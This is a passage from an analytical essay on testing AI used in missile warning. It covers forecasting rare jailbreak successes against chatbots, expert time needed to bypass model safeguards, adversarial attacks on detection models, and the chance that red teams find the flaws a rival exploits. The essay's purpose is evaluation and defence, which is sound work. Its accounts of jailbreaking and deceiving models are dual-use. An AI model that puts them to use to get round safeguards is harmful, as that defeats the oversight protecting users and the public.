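*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting method for companies that test a chatbot on a few hundred prompts and then release it to answer billions. Because a chatbot's answers vary, a prompt it refuses once may succeed on another try. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, measured each prompt's chance of drawing out a forbidden answer, even when that chance was tiny. They then looked at how the chance for the most effective prompt rose as the number of prompts grew.

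The success rate of the most effective prompt, *p*, rose in a regular way as the number of prompts grew. Each tenfold increase in prompts tends to shrink −ln *p* by about the same proportion. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter twice more, the best of 100,000 prompts should work about once in 50 tries. A tester who had sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen none of them work.

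To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the trend to the ten highest scores in a sample of up to 1,000 prompts, then compared the forecasts with the actual results on 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

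The figure was 72% across all the settings for the most effective prompt. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large. But many of the probabilities were so small that even a large ratio made little absolute difference. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

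These results are good enough to help a red team plan. Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between spending a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model and spending it on fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, and 79% when the choice made a large difference. I would be much less comfortable using them to certify a warning system, where a tenfold error could matter a great deal.

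The method would also need adapting because it depends on measuring near misses, and a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image has no success rate to measure. Testers could instead record how close the model came to the wrong answer, but someone would have to show that those margins follow a similar trend.

### The same search, only longer

Both approaches predict what more searching of the same kind would find. Böhme limits his claims to the inputs his tool could generate. Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts, and do not study adversaries who adjust to the model's answers. A rival preparing to deceive a warning system would adjust, and it might start from an idea the testers never had.

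Suppose a red team runs 2,000 simulated scenes using one family of deceptions and estimates a 0.3% chance that the next scene will reveal something new. A rival's physicist then thinks of another family, and the model fails on one in five of those scenes. The 0.3% estimate was correct for the scenes the team was generating, but it didn't protect the model's owner against the other family.

A better-designed test can soften this problem by counting ideas as well as scenes. Say the owner asks 100 specialists, working separately, to propose one kind of attack each, and 25 of the proposals come from only one person. By the Good–Turing formula, there is about a 25% chance that the next specialist will propose a kind nobody has mentioned. The catalogue is clearly incomplete, and the owner has learned this before testing a single attack. With 2 such proposals instead of 25, the owner would have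 some reason for confidence. (Comparing how far the lists of two teams overlap is a related technique.)

A Good–Turing estimate assumes that the rival's specialists think like the owner's. But a state that has spent years on a secret programme may have physicists, stolen documents and test results that no panel of outsiders can match. The estimate can therefore support an upper limit on the probability of success for a stated family of attacks, and may indicate that the list of families is too short, but it can't show that the list is complete.

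### Hours to the first success

Red teams can also report how many hours of expert work it took to break the system, instead of a probability. This number is easy to understand and can rise as defences improve. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than 7 hours for a model released six months later.

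A Pentagon test official told GAO that password-breaking times are a poor measure of security. The difference between 10 minutes and 7 hours doesn't matter to an attacker who has years. The same is true of any amount of time, effort or money that is small compared with what the attacker has available.

A state could assign fifty analysts to an attack for three years, which is about 300,000 hours of work. A red team of ten would need 15 years to put in as many. So a test cannot show directly that an attack would take more work than such a state can put in. At best, many capable teams with full access could each fail after a few thousand hours, and the system's owner could extrapolate from those failures. If full access made testers ten times faster, the team of ten would need only 18 months, which is long for a test but possible for a system meant to last decades.

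I think the official's argument proves less than it seems to, for two reasons. If the same team with the same access needs 10 hours to break one version of a model and 400 to break the next, the second version is probably harder to break, even if a state has the resources to break both. That comparison helps an engineer choose between designs. The time an attack takes also matters when software changes often. Suppose a rival needs nine months to develop a working deception, however many analysts it employs, and an update every six months makes the old ones useless. The rival would never have a deception ready for the current version. FORGE's managers plan continual changes.

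But an update may not fix the weakness. A new version trained on mostly the same data could make the same mistakes, and in at least two of the tests that GAO reviewed, the team exploited flaws that an earlier assessment had already reported. To claim credit for its updates, a programme would have to try the old attacks on each new version.

### Making results comparable

These numbers can't provide a bound if two teams would report different ones for the same system. The simplest reason they might differ is the number of attempts. If an attack works on 2% of attempts, a team that tries it once on each target will report a 2% success rate, while a team that tries ten times and counts any success will report about 18%. A reader who sees only the two figures may conclude that one system is nine times weaker than the other.

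Jones and colleagues show how large this effect can become. In their tests, the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce one, because small chances add up over many prompts. They also had to choose what counted as a harmful answer, and they used three measures: the probability of one exact sentence, the probability of a key word within that sentence, and the share of whole answers containing the key word. The key word produced higher probabilities than the sentence with the same models and prompts.

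Testers of Warning AI would find success harder to define. A deception might delay a warning by 30 seconds, or lower the model's confidence from 95% to 60%, and whether that counts as a success depends on what the people further along the chain would do with the report. For a result to be usable, the testers would have to report their definition of success, the number of attempts, their access, the software version and their level of skill. A second team could then repeat the test under the same conditions. The common framework for assessing AI models that Congress has ordered from the Pentagon could require these details, but because it would cover the whole department, it would still need a definition of failure that suits missile warning.

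### What the government has built for AI

The Pentagon began work on defending learned systems before it had many to protect. In 2019 its research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), launched a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) explained that existing defences protected against specific attacks known in advance, and that it wanted a new generation of defences. DARPA's *GARD* page gives another reason, which is that attacks on learned models needed less and less knowledge of the target. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described its part as a four-year effort.

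GARD's most useful product for red teams is probably Armory, a testbed in which researchers can run a defence against known attacks and get repeatable results. It uses a shared software library that covers both deceptive inputs and corrupted training data, according to DARPA (2021). Two teams can therefore run the same attacks under the same conditions and compare their results, but these tests cover only published attacks. In March 2024 a senior official said that DARPA had passed technology from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

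In January 2025, that office announced a pilot of a different kind of test, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts examined three language models for use in military medicine and reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. That total alone doesn't show how many problems were missed. Under Good–Turing, the estimate also depends on how many people found each problem. If dozens of people ran into each one, the list may be nearly complete, but if most were found by only one person, there are probably many more.

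DOT&E worked with the same office in fiscal year 2023 to prepare for AI in the military commands. It developed new attacks on AI for its red teams and arranged for a military cyber range to provide a permanent environment for practising them. By 2026, though, DOT&E was still asking for more people with the right skills.

DARPA's current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), comes closest to the red team described in this section. It aims to build an AI red team to serve as a model, with its own tools and methods for testing systems in realistic operations. DARPA acknowledges that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", because researchers have mostly tried their attacks in controlled conditions. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, says there is no well-developed way to assess the AI systems already in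 service. He also wants to know what happens when an adversary combines several kinds of attack, which testing one weakness at a time would not show.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a list of answers to prospective bidders, says that the red team will have access to details of the vehicles it is to test, first at the start of the programme and again once the exercises are planned. The programme was still being developed in February 2026, when Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop methods and tools.

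SABER's targets are autonomous air and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. A red team can repeatedly attack such a vehicle on a test range, but it cannot stage a mass missile attack to test a warning satellite. A version of SABER for missile warning would have to rely mostly on simulated launches, and its estimates would hold for the real sensors only to the extent that the simulator matched them.

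## The case that the rival is constrained too

Like a red team that has to work with simulated launches, a rival state can't stage a mass missile attack to test its deception. It also doesn't own the satellite. People who hold the third view start from these limits. They accept that a learned model may fail in more ways than anyone could list, but they argue that a failure becomes a threat only if someone can cause it in the real system, on a chosen day, without revealing the plan beforehand.

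### RAND's attempt to hide from AI

Much of the public evidence comes from a study of hiding targets on the ground. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at the policy research organisation RAND imagined a US force that uses AI to search aerial video, radar images and intercepted speech for a valuable enemy asset. They played the enemy and tried to make the AI miss the asset.

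For the video test, the researchers gave themselves complete knowledge of three detection models. Adding adversarial patterns to the images digitally cut detection to nearly zero. They then printed patterns, attached them to a Jeep and had a drone film it driving through desert and dense foliage. The patterns confused the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve them. The team estimated that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which a military aircraft might watch.

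In the speech test, two simple ways of degrading the recordings did more harm than an attack designed for learned models. A system for identifying speakers was right 82% of the time on clean recordings and 70% of the time under the attack, but only 56% and 32% of the time on the degraded recordings. In the simulated radar test, reflective objects cut a model's detection score from 57 to 32. After the team retrained the model on scenes that included such objects, the score recovered to 56.

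Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. An enemy would have to know a lot about the model and control what the sensor detects, and could often hide objects more cheaply by methods that have nothing to do with AI. The researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the published results were cherry-picked.

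One of their experiments is less reassuring. They trained a small model to sort photographs into ten classes, which it did with 73% accuracy, and attacked it with varying knowledge of how it was built. An attacker with an exact copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the right design, and had to build a substitute, still cut it to 18%. Keeping the model secret preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. The attacker in this experiment could alter every pixel, which a real one could rarely do, and the researchers thought the photographs might be so uniform that the substitute was unusually similar to the original. Even so, not knowing the model hindered the attacker much less than physical conditions had in the desert.

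The study's limited scope matters a great deal for missile warning. The team looked only at missed detections and left false alarms for later work. It also excluded attacks delivered through a network, partly because an intruder with network access could do worse things than fool a model. None of the tests involved infrared satellites or missile launches.

The verdict may also be out of date. While the study was under way, another group published a speech attack that only needed to query the model. It worked through the air in 70–100% of laboratory tests, though the speaker and microphone were side by side in a quiet room. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that attacks that posed little operational risk in 2022 could become more serious.

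Later work has partly confirmed the RAND study, but also points to an easier route of attack that the study left out. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the study to support the view that academic attacks may fail in real situations, but adds that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical if the attacker has access. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) takes a similar position for the US Air Force, calling strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. The GAO and DOT&E findings about military networks apply directly to these ordinary cyberattacks.

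The third view also argues that a model can be easy to fool even when the whole system is not. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes this case for organisations in general, treating the design of the surrounding system and its procedures as a defence. In missile warning, the obvious example is checking that two kinds of sensor agree. Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining sensors, but warn that several can fail together. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to detect her correctly.

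### From a weakness to a usable method

A rival that wanted to cause a missed attack would have five things to get right, roughly in the following order.

A rival would first have to learn which model is in use. Neither SciTec nor the Space Force has announced what FORGE's learned components do, so the rival would need spies or stolen files to find out. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues more broadly that US nuclear weapons are not online and that their control systems are proprietary and redundant. The argument is stronger for the weapons than for warning software, which a thief might reach through a contractor.

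The rival next needs a copy of the system good enough to practise on. A rough copy of the model may work nearly as well as an accurate one. When the RAND team trained the attacker's substitute model on heavily blurred photographs, the attack became only two percentage points weaker. But to copy a warning system, the rival would also have to reproduce the sensor's view and the software that prepares the data, and have some idea of how operators treat the result.

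The rival then has to reach the model. It can either change what the satellite or radar observes, without being able to choose the viewing angle, or break into the network and change the data there. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that the operational difficulties of gaining remote access to NC3 and covert control over it "cannot be overstated", but he thinks most nuclear states have some ability to do so.

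The rival has to keep all this hidden until the day of the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a defender who discovers an attack on a model could develop a countermeasure in days or weeks and install it within hours. An attack that the defender notices may therefore work only once.

Finally, the rival's leaders have to trust an attack that nobody has tested on the real system. A secret trial might expose the method and would tell them little, because they can't see what the American operators see.

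A first strike also requires very high reliability. The RAND team calculated that even if an attack fooled the AI on 99% of video frames, the AI would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, frequently enough to track it. Likewise, if a method hid each of 300 missiles in a large launch with 99% probability, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of hiding all of them would be about 5%.

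The weak point in both calculations is independence, which the RAND team acknowledged is an assumption. If one software fault causes every miss, a method that hides one missile may hide all 300, and the chance of complete success stays near 99%. Testers could learn how independent the misses are by checking whether a model that misses one launch in a simulated attack tends to miss the others too.

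### The price of control

Political scientists have found similar limits in ordinary hacking. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) argues that a secret cyber operation has to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly the operation takes effect once it starts. Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. Control is the attacker's hold over the target system and what happens there. An attacker who improves one tends to lose some of the other two.

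An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target and so makes more mistakes. Attacking more computers raises the chance that a victim will notice, and a discovered attack usually fails because the victim can remove the intruder and repair the flaw. Careful work reduces both risks but takes longer. Maschmeyer examined five Russian operations in Ukraine and concluded that this trade-off limited them, even though the attackers had advantages such as a similar language and spies inside Ukrainian institutions.

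Blinding a warning system before a nuclear strike would require high intensity and very high control, so the rival would have to give up speed. Maschmeyer's example of such an operation is Stuxnet, the computer virus that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It took about five years to develop. A Belarusian antivirus firm discovered it in 2010 because it had spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident. Maschmeyer thinks operations this slow are mostly useless in an urgent crisis and that the victim will probably discover them too early.

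Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that Maschmeyer had ignored several key factors in judging cyber operations to be of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) maintained in his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

The case of missile warning depends on the difference between importance and urgency, though. A rival that starts preparing ten years before a crisis has an important goal but no urgent deadline. It can work slowly for five years, as long as the result stays secret and still works when the crisis comes. The trade-off between speed and control also holds only if everything else is equal. A state that assigns more people to the job, or steals better documents, may gain control without losing speed.

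Money is another constraint. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, weighed the costs and benefits of Stuxnet for both sides. According to a short version of her analysis, International Security's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, the operation probably cost its makers, the United States and Israel, far more than it cost Iran, and it set back the Iranian nuclear programme by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence. Engineers never write down much of what they know about running industrial machinery and instead pass it on in person, so the attackers needed human spies as well as hackers.

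Missile-warning AI may be easier to study than a centrifuge hall, because a model's weights and training data are files that a thief can copy exactly. Unwritten knowledge, such as how crews judge a doubtful report, isn't in those files. Slayton's result also covers only one operation, so it doesn't settle whether attackers generally have the advantage in cyberspace. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), which reviews the literature, finds no consensus among scholars, though they lean towards thinking that attackers do.

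Slayton herself warns against relying on cost alone. Both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at much more than they spent on attacking and defending it, and a determined adversary may spend heavily to get what it wants. A state would probably value few military goals more than surviving a nuclear war.

### What patient states have managed

Stuxnet also shows that a state can rehearse an attack in private. Its makers reportedly tested it on replicas of the plant's equipment. A rival could do the same with a copy of a warning system. If 30 rehearsals all worked, it could say with 95% confidence that the method succeeds at least 90% of the time.

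But that figure describes the copy. If the rival thinks there is only an even chance that the copy behaves like the real system, its overall confidence can't be much above 50% unless the method would also work on a system that behaves differently. DOT&E has the same problem with its virtual copy of the older nuclear command systems, even though it, unlike the rival, can compare the copy with the original. Stuxnet's makers also had more room for error, since an operation against centrifuges can go badly one week and continue the next, while a first strike that depends on the warning system staying silent can be tried only once.

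The evidence that states can stay hidden is firmer. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The group returned to the same organisations over several years, renewed its stolen passwords and did little else except explore the networks. The agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a future crisis or conflict.

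The five-year figure applies to only some of the victims, and several of these were small organisations with limited security. None of the sectors the agencies list is nuclear command. The case shows that a state is willing to wait and that a careful intruder can go unnoticed in a civilian network for far longer than any red team's test lasts, but not that the same group could remain inside a warning system for as long. The agencies eventually found the intruders, as expected if the third view is right. However, known cases can be a misleading guide to how long intrusions last, because nobody can record the length of one that is still undiscovered.

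Patience also changes the arithmetic of the rival's five tasks. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of success on a single try. A rival that tries each one once will complete all five about 3% of the time. If it can make up to three tries at each of the first four, the chance of completing any one of them rises to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all five rises to about 29%. Only the last task, making the method work on the day, has to succeed the first time. (The example assumes that a failed try doesn't alert the defender. If it usually does, the answer moves back towards 3%.)

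### When the model changes

The longer a rival waits to use an attack, the more likely the defender is to have changed the model. Adversarial attacks are specific to a model, as Zhang and colleagues note, so routine maintenance could ruin years of preparation without anyone at the Pentagon knowing.

How much protection this gives depends on how different the new model is. In the photograph experiment, a defender who replaced a stolen model with a fresh one could have expected at best to raise accuracy under attack from 8%, when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, to 18%, when the attacker had none. The researchers also tried keeping spare models in reserve. This required splitting the training data three ways, which weakened each model, and an attacker with no inside knowledge reduced their accuracy to between 10% and 12%. The researchers thought the method worth using only when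 theft of the model was very likely.

Retraining a model against a known attack worked much better in the radar test. But the defender has to know about the attack first. An attack meant to cause a missed detection is hard to notice by design, and a rival saving one for a nuclear war would have no reason to reveal it early.

A model update that may spoil the rival's preparation also makes the defender's test results out of date. Suppose a thorough red-team test takes three months and starts on the day a new version enters service. If the owner updates the model once a year, the defender will have current results for nine months of each year. With an update every four months, the defender will have them for one month in four. With an update every three months, the defender will never have them, because each version will be replaced just as its test ends.

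The owner could instead finish each test before releasing the new version. That closes the gap but keeps the old version, which the rival has been studying, in service for another three months. A rival inside the contractor's network might also see the new version as early as the testers do. Frequent updates therefore make it harder both for the rival to prepare a working attack and for the defender to show that the current version is secure.

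Defenders know when they have changed the model, but the rival may not, so its leaders could keep trusting a deception that stopped working months earlier.

### Access that cannot be revealed

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that secret access to nuclear command is especially dangerous in a crisis. States deter one another partly by letting their weapons be seen, but a rival with secret access to a warning system can't reveal it, because the defender could then remove it. Lindsay calls this the "cyber commitment problem" in *Digital Strangelove* and traces it to the extreme secrecy surrounding such options.

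Each side may then misjudge its position. Suppose the rival believes it has an 80% chance of delaying the defender's warning, while the defender, unaware of the method, puts the chance near zero. Both may expect to gain if the crisis escalates, so neither has a strong reason to back down. If the rival could display its access the way it displays missiles, the defender might make concessions, but the rival would lose the access by revealing it.

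This argument doesn't require the rival's method to work. If the rival's leaders believe it has an 80% chance of success, that belief influences them equally whether the true figure is 80% or 8%. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, supports this. It found that the greater danger was players' overconfidence in their cyber methods, which encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the other side's nuclear forces. It found a secondary danger in players who knew that their own systems were vulnerable and responded by automating decisions or giving junior commanders authority in advance.

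### Fewer attempts, but the same damage

People who stress the rival's difficulties may mean that these make an attempt less likely, or that they limit the damage a rival could do. The first claim is plausible, because leaders who doubt a method and expect retaliation if it fails have good reason not to stake their country on it. The second doesn't follow from the first, because an attack that the warning system missed would be just as destructive even if rivals rarely attempted one.

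Suppose that the difficulties cut the chance of an attempt from 1% a year to 0.1%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one attempt falls from about 39% to about 5%. A government could reasonably take such a large reduction into account when deciding how much to spend on testing, but these figures cover only the chance of an attempt, not what would happen if the rival made one.

Feasibility studies might support a different kind of bound, the minimum effort a successful attack requires. The desert test suggests that this minimum is high for printed patterns seen from a great distance. But each minimum applies to only one method, and a rival will look for the easiest method available, which may be one the researchers never considered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "a stubborn adversary will always find a way to break the system", although the defender can make it extremely costly.

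A low probability of an attempt also depends on the rival judging its own methods well. Suppose the rival has 100 secret methods for blinding a warning system, of which 10 would work. Its experts test them on a copy of the system and approve 90% of the methods that work and 10% of those that don't, which comes to nine of each. Leaders who act only on approved methods would be cautious, since they would have rejected 82 of the 100. Half of the methods they trusted would still fail, and they might not find out until the missiles were in flight.

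## Do testers and rivals find the same flaws?

A red team deprives a rival of an attack method only if it finds the flaw that method relies on and the owner fixes it. Testers could report a hundred serious flaws, and the owner could fix them all, without hindering a rival that relies on a different one. How often this happens depends on how often separate searches of the same system find the same flaws. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software, where governments have long had to decide whether to disclose the flaws they find or keep them secret.

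### Anderson's arithmetic

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that the overlap between the flaws testers and rivals find can be tiny. He imagined a product like Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, can test it for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

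With a million bugs to find, a tester comes across one about every 1,000 hours. Paddy can therefore expect to find one in his first year, and Brian about 10,000. But Brian has put in only a hundredth of the time that any particular bug takes on average, so the chance that he has found Paddy's is

1 − e^(−10,000,000/1,000,000,000), or about 1%.

(The paper prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would be right for 100 million hours. With the paper's own inputs, the defender does ten times worse.)

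Brian would need about 700 million hours of testing for an even chance of finding Paddy's bug. A state would be a much stronger attacker than Paddy. The fifty analysts in the earlier example, with 300,000 hours between them, would find about 300 bugs. After a year's work, Brian would have found roughly three of them.

The argument assumes that there are many bugs, that all are equally hard to find, and that both sides search at random. The result depends heavily on the number of bugs. Suppose the budgets stay the same but the product has only 1,000 bugs, each of which takes an average of a million hours to find. A tester still finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy's first year goes as before. But Brian's 10 million hours are now ten times the average needed to find any given bug, and the chance that he has found Paddy's is over 99.99%. Paddy couldn't tell from his one discovery which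 kind of product he was attacking.

Anderson considered three possibilities that might help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, but Brian is no more likely to have found the bug they find. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a large class of bugs at once. Or designers could make the security-critical part small enough for testers to find all its flaws. He doubted that commercial vendors would do this, because it would make work harder for application developers. A government buying a warning system can require it, at least for the conventional code.

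### What the records show

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure the overlap. The first, RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), used the records of a private group that supplied exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The group built 207 of them between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the underlying flaws outsiders had since found and made public.

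Outsiders found 5.76% of the flaws in the stock in a typical year, 0.87% over 90 days, and about 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group found the flaw (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years), and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The outsiders were everyone in the world who looks for flaws and publishes them, so a single red team working for two weeks would presumably find less, unless its better access made up for the difference.

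The two headline figures are not quite consistent. The researchers' lifetime model assumes a constant risk of discovery, so an average life of 6.9 years would mean that outsiders expose about 13% of the flaws each year, not 6%. The gap probably arises because the lifetime comes from 127 exploits with known dates that were either still secret or publicly exposed. The yearly rate is a median across years and covers a larger stock, including flaws that programmers had accidentally removed while rewriting code. At either rate, a rival would still have most of its stock after a year.

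An exploit seller named Brown disagreed about the lifetime, putting the average closer to one year and the maximum at three, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The RAND data weakly support him. The group had bought nine of its exploits from other people, and the seven of these that outsiders exposed had lasted less than a year and a half on average. Flaws that reach the market may be easier to find than those a skilled team finds for itself.

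Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate using a different method. They collected 2,679 records of mostly high-severity flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL encryption library, and counted how many of the flaws two or more separate parties had reported. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL, which contributed only 57 flaws.

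These figures correct the first version of the paper, which put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and colleagues then discovered that Google's automated testing system had filed many of the Chrome duplicates, and that others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also dropped the July version's claim that rediscovery of flaws held secretly by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

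The corrected rate may still be too low. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, so the count mostly covers the short period before the fix. Records are also incomplete. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, had been there for three years when two groups found it within days of each other, but the project's records credit only one. But some of the duplicates were not truly independent, since researchers who see a colleague find a flaw in a program tend to look there too.

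Herr and colleagues disputed RAND's lower figure and pointed out that outsiders could not check its small, secret dataset. But the two studies measured different overlaps. Everyone in the Harvard records wanted the flaws repaired. RAND compared flaws that one group had kept secret with flaws that had been disclosed publicly, which is much closer to comparing a rival's discoveries with a red team's.

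Neither study can count flaws that someone found but never reported. AI tools found twelve new flaws in OpenSSL after two decades of audits. A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, asked how anyone could know that earlier searchers had missed them.

### Easy flaws and hard ones

The Harvard data also allow a check on Anderson's assumption that all flaws are equally hard to find. If that were true of Chrome, a rediscovery rate of 10.8% would mean that about 6% of the rediscovered flaws had at least two duplicate reports. The actual share was about 20%. For Firefox and Android it was about 30%, where equal difficulty would predict roughly 7% and 12%. Some flaws attract finder after finder while most attract only one. (Slow repairs could explain part of this, because a flaw that stays open longer has more time to collect reports.)

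The most severe flaws also seem less likely to be found twice. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its most severe flaws had a rediscovery rate of 16.9%, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels. If the same holds for military systems, testers would be least likely to rediscover the flaws that a rival values most.

AI tools may have raised the rate since then. In April 2026, Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported that several independent groups using language models had found the same flaws before any public announcement. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were being reported more than once. Another contributor had seen little evidence of this and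 had sent a dozen or so reports to one large project without hearing of a duplicate. At Bagnall's rate, the chance of twelve reports with no duplicates would be under 1%, so either the rate varies a lot between projects or the duplicates had not come to light yet. All three were describing their own experience rather than a systematic count.

A more careful test suggests that AI increases some overlaps in findings much more than others. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 programs as they stood in January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had ten AI models search the old versions. The best configuration found 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs. Most of the models' other findings were also real bugs. Among bugs of the same type, separate runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with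 the maintainers' fixes.

Most of these were ordinary bugs with no bearing on security, so the numbers won't transfer directly. But if a red team and a rival rely on similar models, they may well find many of the same flaws. A rival that anticipates this could run every publicly available tool on its copy of the software and keep only the methods that the tools miss. A rediscovery rate measured on ordinary flaws would then overestimate the share of the rival's methods that a red team will find.

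### The chance that one method survives

Let *c* be the probability that the defender finds and fixes any one of the rival's methods before the rival uses it. If the rival holds *k* methods and the defender's success with one says nothing about its success with the others, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − *c*^*k*.

With five methods and *c* at 0.9, the figure is 41%. With *c* at 0.2, close to the Android rate, it is over 99.9%. It falls below 10% only when *c* reaches about 0.98.

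*c* can be low even when testers find most of a rival's methods, because the owner also has to fix the flaws. If testers find 90% of the methods but the programme fixes only 1 flaw in 20, as one programme in the GAO audit did, *c* is 4.5%. Updates can also disable a rival's exploits even if testers never find the flaws. Exploit developers told RAND that most of their exploits stopped working because someone had changed the code for other reasons, and only some because of rediscovery.

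The formula also assumes that a rival's methods are independent of each other, which may not be true. Five deceptions might all exploit the same weakness in how a model handles glare, so one repair would stop all five. The table gives the chance that at least one of five methods survives under three assumptions about how the methods are related.

| Chance of finding and fixing each method (*c*) | Five separate flaws | Two underlying flaws | One underlying flaw |
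|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 94% |
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | 96% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 19% | 10% |
| 0.98 | 10% | 4% | 2% |

Correlation between the rival's methods therefore helps a defender whose *c* is high, but makes little difference when *c* is low. A rival that understood this would deliberately collect methods with different causes. Correlation also makes the worst outcome, in which all five methods survive, more likely. At *c* = 0.9, the chance of that is 1 in 100,000 if the methods are separate and 1 in 10 if they share a flaw.

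Overlap in what the testers miss only hurts the defender. If five teams each have a 50% chance of finding a given flaw and their failures are unrelated, together they find it 97% of the time, but if they all overlook the same flaws, four of the teams add nothing. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight AI reviewers looked for known security flaws in code changes. The best three together found about nine in ten, but all eight found only one more flaw than the best four. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, far more than if their mistakes had been unrelated.

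The results in *HoF-Bench* (2026) are slightly more hopeful. Of 95 known flaws, the strongest model found 65 in four searches, while one search by each of four leading models would be expected to find 68. Using different models therefore helped slightly more than repeating searches with one. Forty searches by ten models together found 84 flaws and missed 11.

### Estimating the total from two teams

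An owner can't see which flaws a rival has found, but it can hire two red teams and compare the flaws they find. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count how many marked fish are in a second catch.

Say one team reports 40 flaws, another working separately reports 30, and 6 appear on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 30, or 20%. If that is typical, its 40 findings are 20% of all the flaws, and the total is

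40 × 30 / 6 = 200.

Together, the two teams have found 40 + 30 − 6 = 64 of the 200, leaving 136 unfound. If a rival draws its methods from the same 200 and the owner fixes everything reported, *c* is 64/200, or 32%, and a rival with five separate methods almost certainly still has at least one that works.

The estimate is rough because the two searches had so few flaws in common. With four shared findings instead of six, it would have been 300, and with nine it would have been 133. This method compares two searches, while the Good–Turing estimate described earlier counts how often findings recur within one. Both can be badly wrong when some flaws are much harder to find than others.

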